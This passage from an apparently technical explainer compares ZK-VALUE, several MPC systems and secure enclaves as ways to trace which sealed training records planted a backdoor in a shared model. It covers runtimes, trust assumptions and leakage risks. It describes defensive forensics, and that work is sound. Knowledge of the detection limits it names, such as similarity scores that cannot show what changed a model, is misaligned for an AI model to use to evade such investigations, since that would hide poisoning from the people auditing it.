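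ZK-VALUE scores records by whether similar records have the right label. To avoid comparing every pair, it uses random projections to sort records into buckets, so that similar records tend to land together. The scores for a test example depend only on how many records are in its bucket and how many of those have the right label. If a bucket holds four records and three have the right label, each of those three scores 0.34 and the fourth scores −0.27. The scores add up to 0.75, the share of correct labels in the bucket.

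A proof about a few counts is much smaller than one about every distance between records. ZK-VALUE produced a proof in 6 to 135 seconds on ten datasets of 5,404 to 10,000 records, in 38 minutes on a set of 50,000 image embeddings, and in 24 minutes on a set of 60,000. Checking a proof always took less than 4.6 seconds, although the proofs were hundreds of megabytes long, and over a gigabyte for the images.

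Earlier approaches are far more limited. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that ZK-DV, which proves a gradient-based score, reached only 256 records and took about 50 minutes for each seller. They also tried SP1, a general tool that can in theory prove any program's output. On their smallest dataset, it used more than 87 GB of memory and hadn't finished after an hour. Guo and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs impractical for training itself, because the proofs multiply the computation by orders of magnitude.

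The bucket method's accuracy is close to that of the exact nearest-neighbour method it replaces, but not as close as the paper states. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that the two differ by at most 0.033 in both tests, on a scale where chance gives 0.5. Their results support this for finding mislabelled records. For finding records with corrupted features, the bucket method scored 0.076 lower than the exact method on one dataset and much higher on some others.

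ZK-VALUE would be of limited use for tracing a backdoor. It proves that the operator calculated the scores correctly, but the scores measure similarity and don't establish what changed the trained model. The system also handles classification, not text generation. The main problem is that the operator has to see all the data to produce the proof, and the sixteen contributors sealed their records to prevent the operator from seeing them.

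### Trusting a chip or trusting a protocol

The four cryptographic systems all dealt with far smaller tasks than the invented case, which has a million records and a 7-billion-parameter model.

| System | Data | What it evaluated | Running time | What the contributors must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (MPC) | 440 images or 30 patient records per dataset | Logistic regression | About one private training pass | Both parties follow the protocol |
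| Peng and colleagues (MPC) | 65,536 records | Nearest neighbours, or a small neural network | 3.4 or 7.6 hours | Most of the four parties are honest |
| SecDVA (MPC) | One batch of images | One layer of ViT-Tiny | 2.4 hours | The dealer doesn't collude |
| ZK-VALUE (zero-knowledge proof) | Up to 60,000 records | A nearest-neighbour score | 6 seconds to 38 minutes | The operator doesn't misuse the data it sees |

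An enclave with eight B200s could probably compute gradients for the whole invented pool in about four to five hours. An enclave is currently the only realistic choice for influence estimation or retraining on a language model.

Cryptography is a strong option when the evidence has to last. An investigator can check a zero-knowledge proof years later, regardless of which processor produced it. An attestation loses much of its value once somebody learns to forge attestations from that type of processor, unless a log shows that the attestation predates the attack.

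The two approaches can also be combined. If the operator ran ZK-VALUE's prover inside an enclave, the hardware would hide the records and the proof would show that the scores were correct. An attacker who broke the enclave could read the data but couldn't forge the result. The prover ran on an ordinary 64-core server with 256 GB of memory, and a confidential virtual machine can be that large.

A phrase search may be simple enough for MPC alone. It needs roughly one equality test per byte of text, or 2 billion for the pool. SecDVA ran a million comparable tests, each checking whether a hidden number was positive, in 1.79 seconds with 2.2 GB of traffic. At that rate, the search would take about an hour and send 4.4 TB, compared with two seconds in an enclave. This is a rough estimate for an untested design, and the contributors would have to split their records between two servers that don't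 collude. But an hour is reasonable for an investigation, and the contributors wouldn't have to trust a chip manufacturer.

Neither an enclave nor MPC makes the answer itself safe to release. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined party could in theory reconstruct the data or the model from many appraisals. They suggest revealing only whether the dataset's value exceeds an agreed threshold. Naming the hospital with the most matches for a patient's name would reveal just as much under MPC as in an enclave. The contributors would still need the same rules for releasing answers, and a log of every attempt.
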